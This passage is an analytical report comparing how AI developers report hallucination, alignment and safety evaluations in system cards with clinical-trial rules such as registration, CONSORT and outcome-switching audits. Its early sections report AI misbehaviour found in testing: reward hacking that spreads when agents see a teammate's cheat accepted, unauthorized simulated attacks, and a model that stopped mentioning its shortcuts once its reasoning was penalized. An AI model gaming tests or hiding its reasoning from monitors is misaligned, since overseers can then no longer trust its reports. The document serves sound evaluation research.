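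A rate of zero also has a margin of error. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of producing none. For 125 runs, the limit is 2.4%. OpenAI's card doesn't give the number of runs in the planted-answer test, but it reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of them. Even one such run would round to 0.2% only if there were more than 400 runs in total, so the limit is below about 0.75%, provided the runs were independent.

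That limit applies only to the tasks in the test. OpenAI notes that the test has just two planted services and doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity exercises simulated by language models, the reverse of the order in OpenAI's test. Both testers had switched off safeguards designed to block such attacks, so different scenarios are a likelier explanation for the reversal than different safeguards.

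What an agent has already seen can affect its cheating rate as much as the choice of model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far below the rate for agents working in teams.

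### Cheating that the grader misses

Graders can also miss cheating. UK AISI uses a language model to search the record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and advises readers to treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every successful cheat its search tool found, which removes most false alarms but can't recover cheats the tool missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat that a program can detect, so it doesn't rely on a judge. This should be more reliable for the planted cheats, but a model may find others that nobody planted.

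As with factual errors, missed cases distort a comparison most when they are harder to spot in one model than in the other. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not mentioning it. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

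How much the model's use of shortcuts changed depends on what the percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all shortcuts taken, every 100 shortcuts before the change (about 89 discussed, 11 not) became about 55 afterwards (35 discussed, 20 not). The total fell by about 45%, but unmentioned shortcuts nearly doubled. If the percentages are shares of runs, unmentioned shortcuts rose by 25 percentage points, and the total fell only if the model had previously taken and discussed shortcuts in more than about 41% of runs. Either way, a grader that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have measured a 61% improvement. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

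The same problem could affect one of OpenAI's main alignment results. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports in the same card that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, a 53% fall in flags would mean a real fall of about 37%. These catch rates are invented. The true effect may be small, because OpenAI found the decline in monitorability mainly in tests that told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI could measure the effect by having people check a random sample of unflagged runs from both models for missed misbehaviour.

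## What clinical trial reporting standards require

Readers of a system card usually can't tell whether the developer chose its definitions, denominators and comparisons before or after seeing the results. Clinical trial rules require researchers to publish their main choices in advance and to account for every patient afterwards.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new antidepressant works better than a placebo, and plans to enrol 200 patients.

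### From plan to publication

The company starts by registering the trial in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. The entry describes the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and what the researchers will measure. It names a primary outcome, the one measurement that will test the trial's main question, and usually several secondary ones. Since 2004, a committee of leading medical journal editors has had a policy of considering a trial for publication only if the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. US law is slightly looser, since a 2007 act requires registration within 21 days of the first enrolment, according to *Identification Design* (2025). The entry remains public even if the company never publishes the results.

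A registry entry is short, so the researchers also write a protocol, the full plan of the trial. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should cover, including the dose, the number of patients and the reason for it, the outcomes, how the researchers will look for harms, and the sponsor's authority over the analysis and publication. A separate analysis plan can specify the statistics in more detail. The committee that oversees the trial should approve the protocol before any patient receives a treatment, and the analysis plan before the data are final.

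Researchers often have good reasons to change these plans, but they should record each change with its date and reason. They should also state in advance whether anyone will check the results early, because repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), if researchers check five times during a trial and accept a 5% risk each time, the overall risk rises to about 19%.

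A computer then randomly assigns 100 patients to the drug and 100 to the placebo, so that the groups differ only by chance. Ideally, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who is taking the drug.

Researchers report a completed trial using CONSORT, a checklist that dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Researchers should state where readers can find the registration, protocol and analysis plan, and list any outcomes or analyses they added later. For each main result, they should give the figures for both groups, the difference between them and the margin of error. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as recovery, they should give both the absolute and the relative difference. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to publish the error rates behind its statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made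 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims.

CONSORT covers what researchers report, not how they run the trial. A badly designed trial can satisfy every item on its checklist, though readers are then much more likely to notice the flaws.

### Defining an outcome completely

Naming only "depression" as the primary outcome would leave the company many ways to measure success. In 2011, researchers led by Deborah Zarin proposed five elements for defining an outcome, which CONSORT and SPIRIT now use. The example in the table, from Hopewell and colleagues, uses the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), on which a clinician scores ten symptoms and a higher total means worse depression.

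| Element | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The condition or concept of interest | Depression |
| Specific measurement | The instrument | MADRS total score |
| Specific metric | The value used for each patient | Change from the start of the trial |
| Method of aggregation | How to combine the patients' values | Share of patients whose score falls by at least 50% |
| Time point | When the measurement takes place | 8 weeks after random assignment |

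Changing one element can reverse the result. Suppose five patients take the drug and five take the placebo, and all ten start with a MADRS score of 30. After eight weeks, everyone on the drug scores 16, and the placebo patients score 14, 14, 22, 22 and 28. The average fall is 14 points on the drug and 10 on the placebo, so the drug looks better. But if the measure is the share of patients whose score falls by at least half, the placebo looks better, because two placebo patients score 15 or less and nobody on the drug does. A company that chose the measure after seeing the scores could pick the average and report a success.

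Many registered outcomes leave such choices open. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an entry that lists only a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, and four time points (weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12). The entry meets the journal editors' requirements, yet up to 27 results could fit it. If these results were independent and the drug had no effect, there would be about an even chance that at least one significantly favoured the drug. The real chance is lower because all 27 would come from the same patients' answers, but still well above the 2.5% chance for a single result.

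Ying and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version with six elements. It replaces the method of aggregation with two details about each patient's value: whether researchers treat it as a number or a category, and what cutoff they use, if any. Researchers can easily change a cutoff such as "at least 50%" once they have the data. Ying and colleagues tested their version on 225 registered trials with 3,424 outcomes, revising it whenever they found an outcome it couldn't describe.

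Researchers rarely define outcomes completely when they register a trial, which is when complete definitions would be most useful. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, examined 538 outcomes that researchers had registered before starting 75 trials. Only 12.8% had complete definitions, compared with 74.5% in the latest versions of the same entries, which include results. Researchers therefore added most of the detail after registration, when it could no longer show that they had made their choices in advance.

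"Hallucination" is a domain in the same sense as "depression". Before training a model, a developer could promise to report its hallucination rate and still be free to choose the questions, grader and denominator afterwards.

### Accounting for every patient

CONSORT also includes a flow diagram, which shows how many patients the researchers considered, assigned to each group, treated as planned, followed to the end and included in the main analysis. Where the number falls from one stage to the next, the diagram should give the reasons. Readers can then see whether patients left one group more often than the other.

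This can decide whether a drug appears to work. Suppose the antidepressant trial ends as follows.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Completed treatment | 70 | 90 |
| Recovered among those who completed | 42 (60%) | 45 (50%) |
| Stopped treatment early | 30 | 10 |
| Recovered among those who stopped | 4 | 1 |
| Recovered among all assigned | 46 (46%) | 46 (46%) |

Among patients who completed treatment, the recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher with the drug, but there is no difference when all the patients assigned to each group are counted. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the patients who completed treatment are not a random selection from them. Thirty people stopped taking the drug, perhaps because of side effects or because they weren't getting better. Few of them recovered, so leaving them out removes many of the drug's failures.

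Intention-to-treat analysis means analysing everyone in the group to which the researchers assigned them. Hopewell and colleagues describe it as the widely recommended approach. A per-protocol analysis includes only patients who followed the plan. Researchers may reasonably want to know how well the drug works for people who take it properly, but this analysis can easily mislead them for the reason just given. Hopewell and colleagues also advise against relying on labels such as "modified intention-to-treat", because researchers use them to mean different things. The report should state exactly who was in each analysis.

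The table assumes that the researchers kept in touch with patients who stopped treatment. If they had lost contact with all 40, the number who recovered could be from 42 to 72 on the drug and from 45 to 55 on the placebo. The drug could then be up to 27 points better or 13 points worse. Researchers can estimate the missing results from other information about the patients, but the estimates depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Under CONSORT, researchers should therefore report how they handled missing data, and Hopewell and colleagues recommend checking whether other assumptions would change the conclusion. Many trials lack results for more than 10% of their patients.

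Counting only attempted answers in an AI test has a similar effect to counting only patients who completed treatment. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini was far more accurate than o4-mini per attempt, but slightly less accurate over the whole test. Accuracy per attempt compares the two models on different sets of questions, because they did not attempt the same ones.

A model's abstention differs from a patient's dropout in two ways. When researchers lose contact with a patient, they don't know whether the patient recovered, but when a model abstains, the tester has the whole response and only has to decide how to count it. Abstaining may also be the best thing the model can do, whereas a drug is never prescribed to make patients stop taking it. If testers applied the trial rule too literally and counted every abstention as a failure, they would again be rewarding guessing. The better lesson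 from trials is to publish the number of responses in every category, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

AI tests have a closer equivalent of lost patients: runs that crash and questions that a safety filter blocks before the model can respond. In both cases, the tester doesn't know what the model would have answered. Leaving out these cases without reporting how many there were creates the same uncertainty as leaving out patients.

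### Evidence that registration changes results

The best-known evidence comes from heart research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. These were all the trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease that met their criteria and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

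Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers in the earlier trials could measure many outcomes and present the most successful as the main result. In support, they point out that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those as their main results, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome.

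The fall in the success rate is too large to put down to chance, but registration is only one possible cause. Kaplan and Irvin considered several others. Tougher comparisons don't explain the fall, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. A loss of industry support doesn't explain it either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had that support. They take improvements in ordinary heart care more seriously, since a new treatment has less to add when patients are already doing well. Another possible cause is that the institute helped to run nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change.

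A change in the outcomes measured explains little of the fall in the share of trials that found a benefit. Many of the earlier trials measured blood pressure, narrowing of the arteries or something similar, which is easier to improve than survival. But the share also fell among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, about 7 of 14 such trials found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

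The dates in the tables are a bigger problem for the registration theory. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Most of these probably began before they could register there, so "registered" means registered before publication, not necessarily before the first patient enrolled. None of the 12 found a benefit. Registering late might still have discouraged researchers from changing the outcome, but advance registration can't explain these results. Large trials also often fail to find a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

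A study of antidepressants gives stronger evidence of the problem that registration is meant to solve, because it compares two accounts of the same trials. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. In 2008, a team led by Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the papers in medical journals. The figures below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review that summarizes the study.

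| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials were positive, or 51%. The drugs' average benefit over placebo also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. Most of the distortion came from unpublished trials, but 11 trials that the FDA didn't consider positive were published as positive.

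*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) comes closer than the earlier study to testing registration directly. It repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, when many journals already required registration. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA judged negative, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved.

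Registered trials in this newer group were also reported better than unregistered ones. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 were published, while six of the other eight were not. Among the negative trials, journals accurately reported six of the eight with a number but only one of the seven without. These numbers are small, and five of the seven unregistered negative trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could account for much of the gap. Even so, registration probably makes it harder for a trial to go unpublished. It is less clear how well it stops researchers from choosing a flattering outcome, especially when they haven't fully defined the outcome.

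### How well researchers follow CONSORT

The main evidence on CONSORT comes from a review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research. It combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. As Hopewell and colleagues report, trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT covered 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in other journals. This doesn't prove the checklist was responsible, because journals that endorse it may have stricter editors or attract more careful researchers.

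Trial reports remain incomplete long after the first checklist appeared. According to Hopewell and colleagues' companion article, only half of the trials published in 2000 and 2006 specified a primary outcome. Reporting is better in more recent samples from particular fields, but two-thirds still lack a complete definition of the primary outcome. Among 184 drug trials published in four leading journals in 2015 and 2016, 28% gave no details of how the researchers collected data on harms. In 622 anaesthesiology trials, only 14% of reports made clear whether the patients, the staff who treated them and the people who collected the data knew who was receiving which treatment. That share rose slowly, from 10% to 26% over the years studied.

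In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, 17% of papers published before 2000 included a flow diagram, compared with 56% of later papers. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review that found that papers with a diagram reported what happened to patients much more fully. Again, this may be because careful researchers are more likely to include one.

Part of the explanation is that many journals don't require compliance. In a 2014 survey of 168 prominent medical journals, only 78 stated that authors must have registered all recent trials. Endorsing a checklist takes little effort, but checking every paper against it takes an editor's time. Hopewell and colleagues recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing where the paper covers each item, which at least makes omissions easier to spot.

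### Medicine's own rules for AI

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends these guidelines with 14 items for randomized trials of treatments or tests that involve an AI system. Researchers should state which version of the system they used, how they selected its input data and handled poor-quality data, and describe any analysis of its errors. They should also explain how people used its output. For example, researchers testing software that reads X-rays should say whether a doctor could overrule it.

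TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or evaluate large language models for use in health care. It extends TRIPOD, which covers research on models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Its 19 main items are divided into 50 smaller ones, including the model's version, the prompts, and how people judged its answers. TRIPOD-LLM suits system cards better than CONSORT-AI does, because CONSORT-AI is for randomized trials, which developers rarely use to test language models. But both guidelines cover medical research papers, and neither obliges an AI developer to report anything about a general-purpose model.

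## Outcome switching and how to audit it

Registering a primary outcome protects readers only if somebody later compares the plan with the published paper. Researchers who have made this comparison found frequent differences, which the papers rarely mentioned. An auditor can check system cards in a similar way, but developers seldom publish a plan to compare them with.

### What counts as outcome switching

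Researchers switch outcomes when they report different outcomes from the ones they named in advance and don't disclose the change. Suppose the antidepressant trial's registered primary outcome is the average change in MADRS score after eight weeks.

| What the researchers do | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Present the recovery rate as the main result and omit the MADRS change or call it secondary, without comment | Outcome switching |
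| Make the same change, but report it and explain why | Declared change |
| Report the MADRS change as planned and add a sleep score, labelled as unplanned | Exploratory outcome |
| Add the sleep score without a label | Outcome switching |
| Never publish the trial | Unreported study |

A declared change can still bias the result if the researchers made it after seeing the data, but readers know about it and can be more cautious. An unreported study is a separate problem, because there is no paper to compare with the plan.

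Suppose the drug has no effect and the researchers test 10 independent outcomes, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive on each. The chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40.

On average, half of these false positives would favour the placebo. The chance that at least one outcome favours the drug is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome named in advance. Researchers who can choose their main result afterwards are therefore about nine times as likely to report a false success. The real figure is usually lower, since outcomes measured in the same patients aren't independent.

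### Danish protocols and published papers

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first such audit of a representative group of trials, published as *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004). They obtained the protocols of 274 randomized trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. For the 102 trials with results published by 2003, they compared the latest version of each protocol, including amendments, with every paper that gave final results.

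In 82 of the 102 trials, the protocol or a paper defined a primary outcome. The audit found major discrepancies in 51 of those 82 (62%), and some had more than one kind.

| Discrepancy | Trials |
|---|---|
| A planned primary outcome lost its primary status in the papers | 26 |
| A planned primary outcome was missing from the papers | 20 |
| An outcome planned as non-primary became primary | 12 |
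| A new primary outcome appeared that was not in the protocol | 11 |

None of the papers acknowledged that the protocol had changed.

It is less clear that the researchers were choosing flattering results. The discrepancies favoured statistically significant primary outcomes in 16 trials, non-significant ones in 14, and both in 11. In the other 10, the direction was unclear. Chan and colleagues point out that some omitted results may have been significant but in favour of the comparison treatment. Some protocols were also vague about which outcome was primary.

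The evidence of bias is stronger for how fully researchers reported their outcomes. An outcome was fully reported if the paper gave enough data for others to combine it with results from other trials. For measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high if the result was statistically significant. Odds that much higher would fit, for example, full reporting of 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the rest.

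Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 had left some out. Asking researchers what they left out evidently can't replace checking a written plan.

### COMPare's procedure and results

In 2015, a team based mainly at the University of Oxford audited every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals. The team checked the papers as they appeared and wrote to the journals about any problems. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsing its guideline. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes the project, which has the same name. For each trial, the team took the following steps.

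1. Collect the paper, its appendices, the protocol and the registry entry, including earlier versions of the entry.
2. Find out which outcomes the researchers had named before the trial began. The team used a protocol from before the start or a later one that recorded changes. If neither was public, it used the last registry entry from before the start.
3. List every planned outcome, counting each time point separately.
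4. Search the paper and appendices for each planned outcome, and note any that had changed from primary to secondary or the reverse.
5. List the outcomes in the paper that were not in the plan, and note whether the authors declared them as new.
6. Have a second researcher check the work and a senior academic repeat it, then resolve any disagreements.
7. If there were undeclared discrepancies, send the journal a standard letter that gives the facts and makes no comment on motives.
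8. Publish the data and correspondence, and record what happens to the letter.

Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published / sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 / 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 / 2 |
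| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 / 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 / 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 / 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 / 58 |

The team sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%), but this figure makes the problem look worse than it was, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had 20 trials with discrepancies, even though its papers correctly reported 27 of their 28 primary outcomes. More seriously, 13 of the 67 trials (19%) had at least one unreported primary outcome. The closest figure in the Danish audit is 26%, or 20 of the 76 trials whose protocols named a primary outcome. The two audits' results are therefore closer than 62% and 87% might suggest, since those percentages count different things.

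Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight audits that examined the effect on statistical significance, switching favoured significant results in about half the trials. COMPare measured how often researchers departed from their plans, but not how often the departures made a treatment look better.

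COMPare's classification seems reliable. Authors and editors had good reason to look for mistakes in the published data, but the team accepted only two corrections among 756 discrepancies. The team also followed the rule it was enforcing by disclosing in its paper two outcomes that it added after writing its protocol.

### What editors and authors objected to

Twenty teams of authors replied to the published letters. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed the replies in a companion paper, *COMPare: Qualitative analysis of researchers' responses* (2019). They were judging criticism of their own work, but they published the correspondence so that others could check their conclusions.

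CONSORT allows disclosed changes to a trial's plan, and COMPare counted them as correct reporting. This addresses the objection from the editors of *Annals*, who wrote that a plan can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship".

The *Annals* editors also considered registry entries unreliable and preferred protocols. So did COMPare, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began, and none of the five in *Annals* did. One *Annals* paper stated that the protocol was available on request. When the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential, and the journal later corrected the statement. If a private protocol and a public registry entry name different outcomes, researchers can choose between them once they know the results. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes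 from about the same time.

*JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said there wasn't room to report every planned outcome, yet papers in the sample added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes. One *Lancet* paper blamed the word limit for its incomplete description of two of its three primary outcomes, but it included 16 unplanned ones.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* also argued that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but few will spend several hours doing so for every paper. Other editors and authors argued that the discrepancies didn't affect a trial's main conclusion. That may often be true, but readers can't confirm it without the missing results, and CONSORT makes no exception for it.

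PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood pressure drugs, had a better argument because its researchers settled their analysis plan before they learned which patients had received which drug. They therefore couldn't pick the outcome on which their preferred drug did best, so the risk of bias was much smaller. As Goldacre and colleagues replied, CONSORT still requires researchers to report changes made after a trial begins, but a late change is less worrying if they made it without knowing the results.

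The investigators in one *BMJ* trial objected to COMPare counting each time point as a separate outcome. COMPare was right to check time points, because a treatment may seem to work after three months but not after twelve. But its method can turn one decision about when to measure patients into many discrepancies. COMPare counted 21 undeclared outcomes in this trial, apparently most of the *BMJ*'s total of 25. The number of undeclared outcomes per trial is therefore a poor guide to how many separate choices the investigators made.

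The letters led to few corrections. Eight author teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and the *BMJ* issued the only formal correction of a trial's outcome reporting. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told COMPare that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, but said it had planned this before COMPare raised its concerns.

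### Comparing one system card with the next

COMPare's second step is the hardest to apply to system cards because it requires a list of outcomes written before the tests, which AI developers don't usually publish. The best substitute is an earlier card from the same developer. An auditor can list the hallucination metrics in the earlier card, look for each in the later one, and record what changed and whether the developer gave a reason.

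Without a prior plan, this comparison can show that a developer changed a metric but not that it engaged in outcome switching, because reporting a test once doesn't commit the developer to repeating it. The comparison also can't reveal tests that a developer ran but never published.

The table below compares the main sections on hallucination or honesty in selected cards from each developer. The comparison starts with the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI, which used SimpleQA and PersonQA (a set of questions about public figures), and the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 for Anthropic.

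| Cards compared | Kept | Dropped | Redefined | Added | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | SimpleQA | PersonQA | None | ChatGPT prompts; biographies and detailed factual answers | For some additions |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | ChatGPT prompts, with rates per claim and per response | SimpleQA; biographies and detailed factual answers | Probably the prompts or the grading | None | No |
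| GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra | Share of responses with an error | Representative ChatGPT prompts; errors per claim | Any error now counts, not only major ones | Conversations flagged by users; whether the model repeats the flagged error | No |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, false premises | None | Net score becomes a primary metric | Human comparisons; questions in 12 languages | For the net score |
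| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | AA-Omniscience | 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, false premises, human comparisons, questions in 12 languages | None | MASK (whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure); tests of overconfidence and careless investigation | No |

These cards are not all consecutive, so a developer may have made or explained a change in between. For example, OpenAI already used flagged conversations in its April 2026 GPT-5.5 card.

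No hallucination test appears in all four OpenAI cards, so a reader can't track a single rate from o3 to Astra. The removal of PersonQA looks the most suspicious. By OpenAI's own figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% of PersonQA questions, about twice the 16% rate of the older o1, and four months later OpenAI left the test out of the GPT-5 card. But OpenAI kept SimpleQA in that card and reported a 40% error rate for GPT-5 Thinking, so it probably wasn't removing every unflattering test.

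The changes in OpenAI's Astra card don't all favour the new model either. Using flagged conversations may exaggerate the model's improvement, but it also raises the model's absolute error rate, as does counting minor errors. OpenAI stopped reporting errors per claim, even though GPT-5.5 had improved much more on that measure than on errors per response. Like the Danish audit, this comparison shows many unexplained changes but no consistent direction.

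Anthropic's cards are easier to follow because those for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 5 all include AA-Omniscience, but Anthropic has changed which measure it emphasizes. In the Opus 4.5 card, it graded answers as correct, incorrect or unsure, and began its findings with the model's record share of correct answers. In the Opus 4.6 card, it made net score a primary metric because net score rewards a model for abstaining instead of guessing. Opus 4.6 had the highest net scores.

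Three months later, Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of wrong answers of six models on every factual benchmark. In the model's card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic calls this share "the most direct measure of factual hallucination". In July 2026, Anthropic opened the factual section of the Opus 5 card with net score. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on net score but gave a larger share of wrong answers.

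In all four cards, Anthropic emphasized a measure on which the new model had improved. A reader of clinical trials would be suspicious of this pattern. But Anthropic also charted Opus 5's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and disclosed the rise in hallucinations in the card's summary. It changed the order of the results without hiding any of them, and no earlier plan had specified which should come first.

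The choice affects which model looks better. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If these are percentage points and a correct answer earns one point, Opus 5 scores better when a wrong answer loses less than 11/6, or about 1.8 points. Opus 4.8 was the better model for users who would set a higher penalty.

Chance alone can also give a developer an apparent improvement to report. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the developer compares them on five independent measures. If ties are impossible, the new model has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of scoring better on at least one. Unless the developer named a main measure in advance, readers can't tell whether it would have emphasized a different one if the results had been different.

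### The GPT-6 Astra change log

A trial registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, and COMPare used them to recover the original outcomes. The closest equivalent in a system card is the change log, where a developer records corrections made after publication. OpenAI's log for GPT-6 Astra has dated entries for several changes to its tests.

On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised its section on metagaming, a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. The new name, "verbalized metagaming", makes clear that OpenAI can measure this only when the model writes it down in its reasoning. OpenAI also removed a chart comparing models on an earlier metric, "to reduce confusion". On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, the health benchmark it had misconfigured. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and gave Astra's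 results on the new versions in an appendix.

These changes count as declared by COMPare's standard, because OpenAI told readers what it had changed and when, and explained the correction, the new name and the missing chart. A declaration made after publication can't rule out that the results influenced the decision, but it lets readers ask whether they did.

The log is less useful for judging how much the changes mattered. It doesn't give the old HealthBench scores, so someone who reads only the current card can't tell whether the correction raised or lowered them. That reader also can't tell whether the missing chart was confusing or merely unfavourable. Anthropic's log for Opus 4.6 handles one correction better by giving both the old and new scores on a test of image understanding (70.7% and 70.6%), so readers can see that the difference is trivial.

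OpenAI also retired two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling". It says in the body of the Astra card, instead of the log, that recent models had saturated them. This too is a declared change with a reason, although OpenAI doesn't give Astra's scores on the retired tests.

### When developers replace saturated tests

Developers have a good reason to replace saturated tests. If every recent model scores close to 100%, the remaining differences may be due to chance or mistakes in the answer key, and a harder test will reveal more. Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's test of whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, so repeating that test with every new model will reveal little about further progress. Keeping old tests would also add length to cards that are already long.

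Saturation explains only some of the changes in the table. It plausibly explains why Anthropic dropped its false-premise test, since Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both scored above 96% and Anthropic had called the test effectively saturated. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card still had a section on false premises, so the test disappeared between May and July 2026. But saturation can't explain why OpenAI dropped SimpleQA, on which GPT-5 Thinking still made many errors. OpenAI may have preferred tests with web search because they are closer to how people use ChatGPT. That would be a reasonable explanation, but developers need to tell readers which reason applies.

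A saturated test can also detect when a later model is worse. Anthropic kept a set of 150 malicious coding requests in its Opus 4.6 card for this purpose, even though recent models refused almost all of them and Opus 4.6 refused all but one. If a later model refused only 80%, the old test would show the decline, while a new test with no earlier results might not.

A simple remedy is to run the old and new tests side by side for one release. Developers often already do half of this by running older models on the new test. That allows a fair comparison on the new test, but it doesn't show whether the old test would have given a different result. Suppose a developer obtains these error rates.

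| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4% | 8% |
| New test | 20% | 10% |

If the developer publishes only the new test's results, it can announce that errors have halved, even though the old test shows that they have doubled on another set of tasks. Both results are useful, and requiring the developer to publish both prevents it from using the new test to hide a decline.

The Astra card's HealthBench results show that this is practical. OpenAI considers the original benchmark close to the limit of what it can measure and recommends a newer version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, but it still reports all four versions. The scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted for answer length, are as follows.

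| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 | +4.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 | +3.5 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 | +1.3 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0 |

The version that OpenAI recommends shows the largest gain. This could be because it separates strong models better, as OpenAI argues. The lack of change on the nearly saturated Consensus version fits that explanation. Readers can assess the argument because they have all four results.

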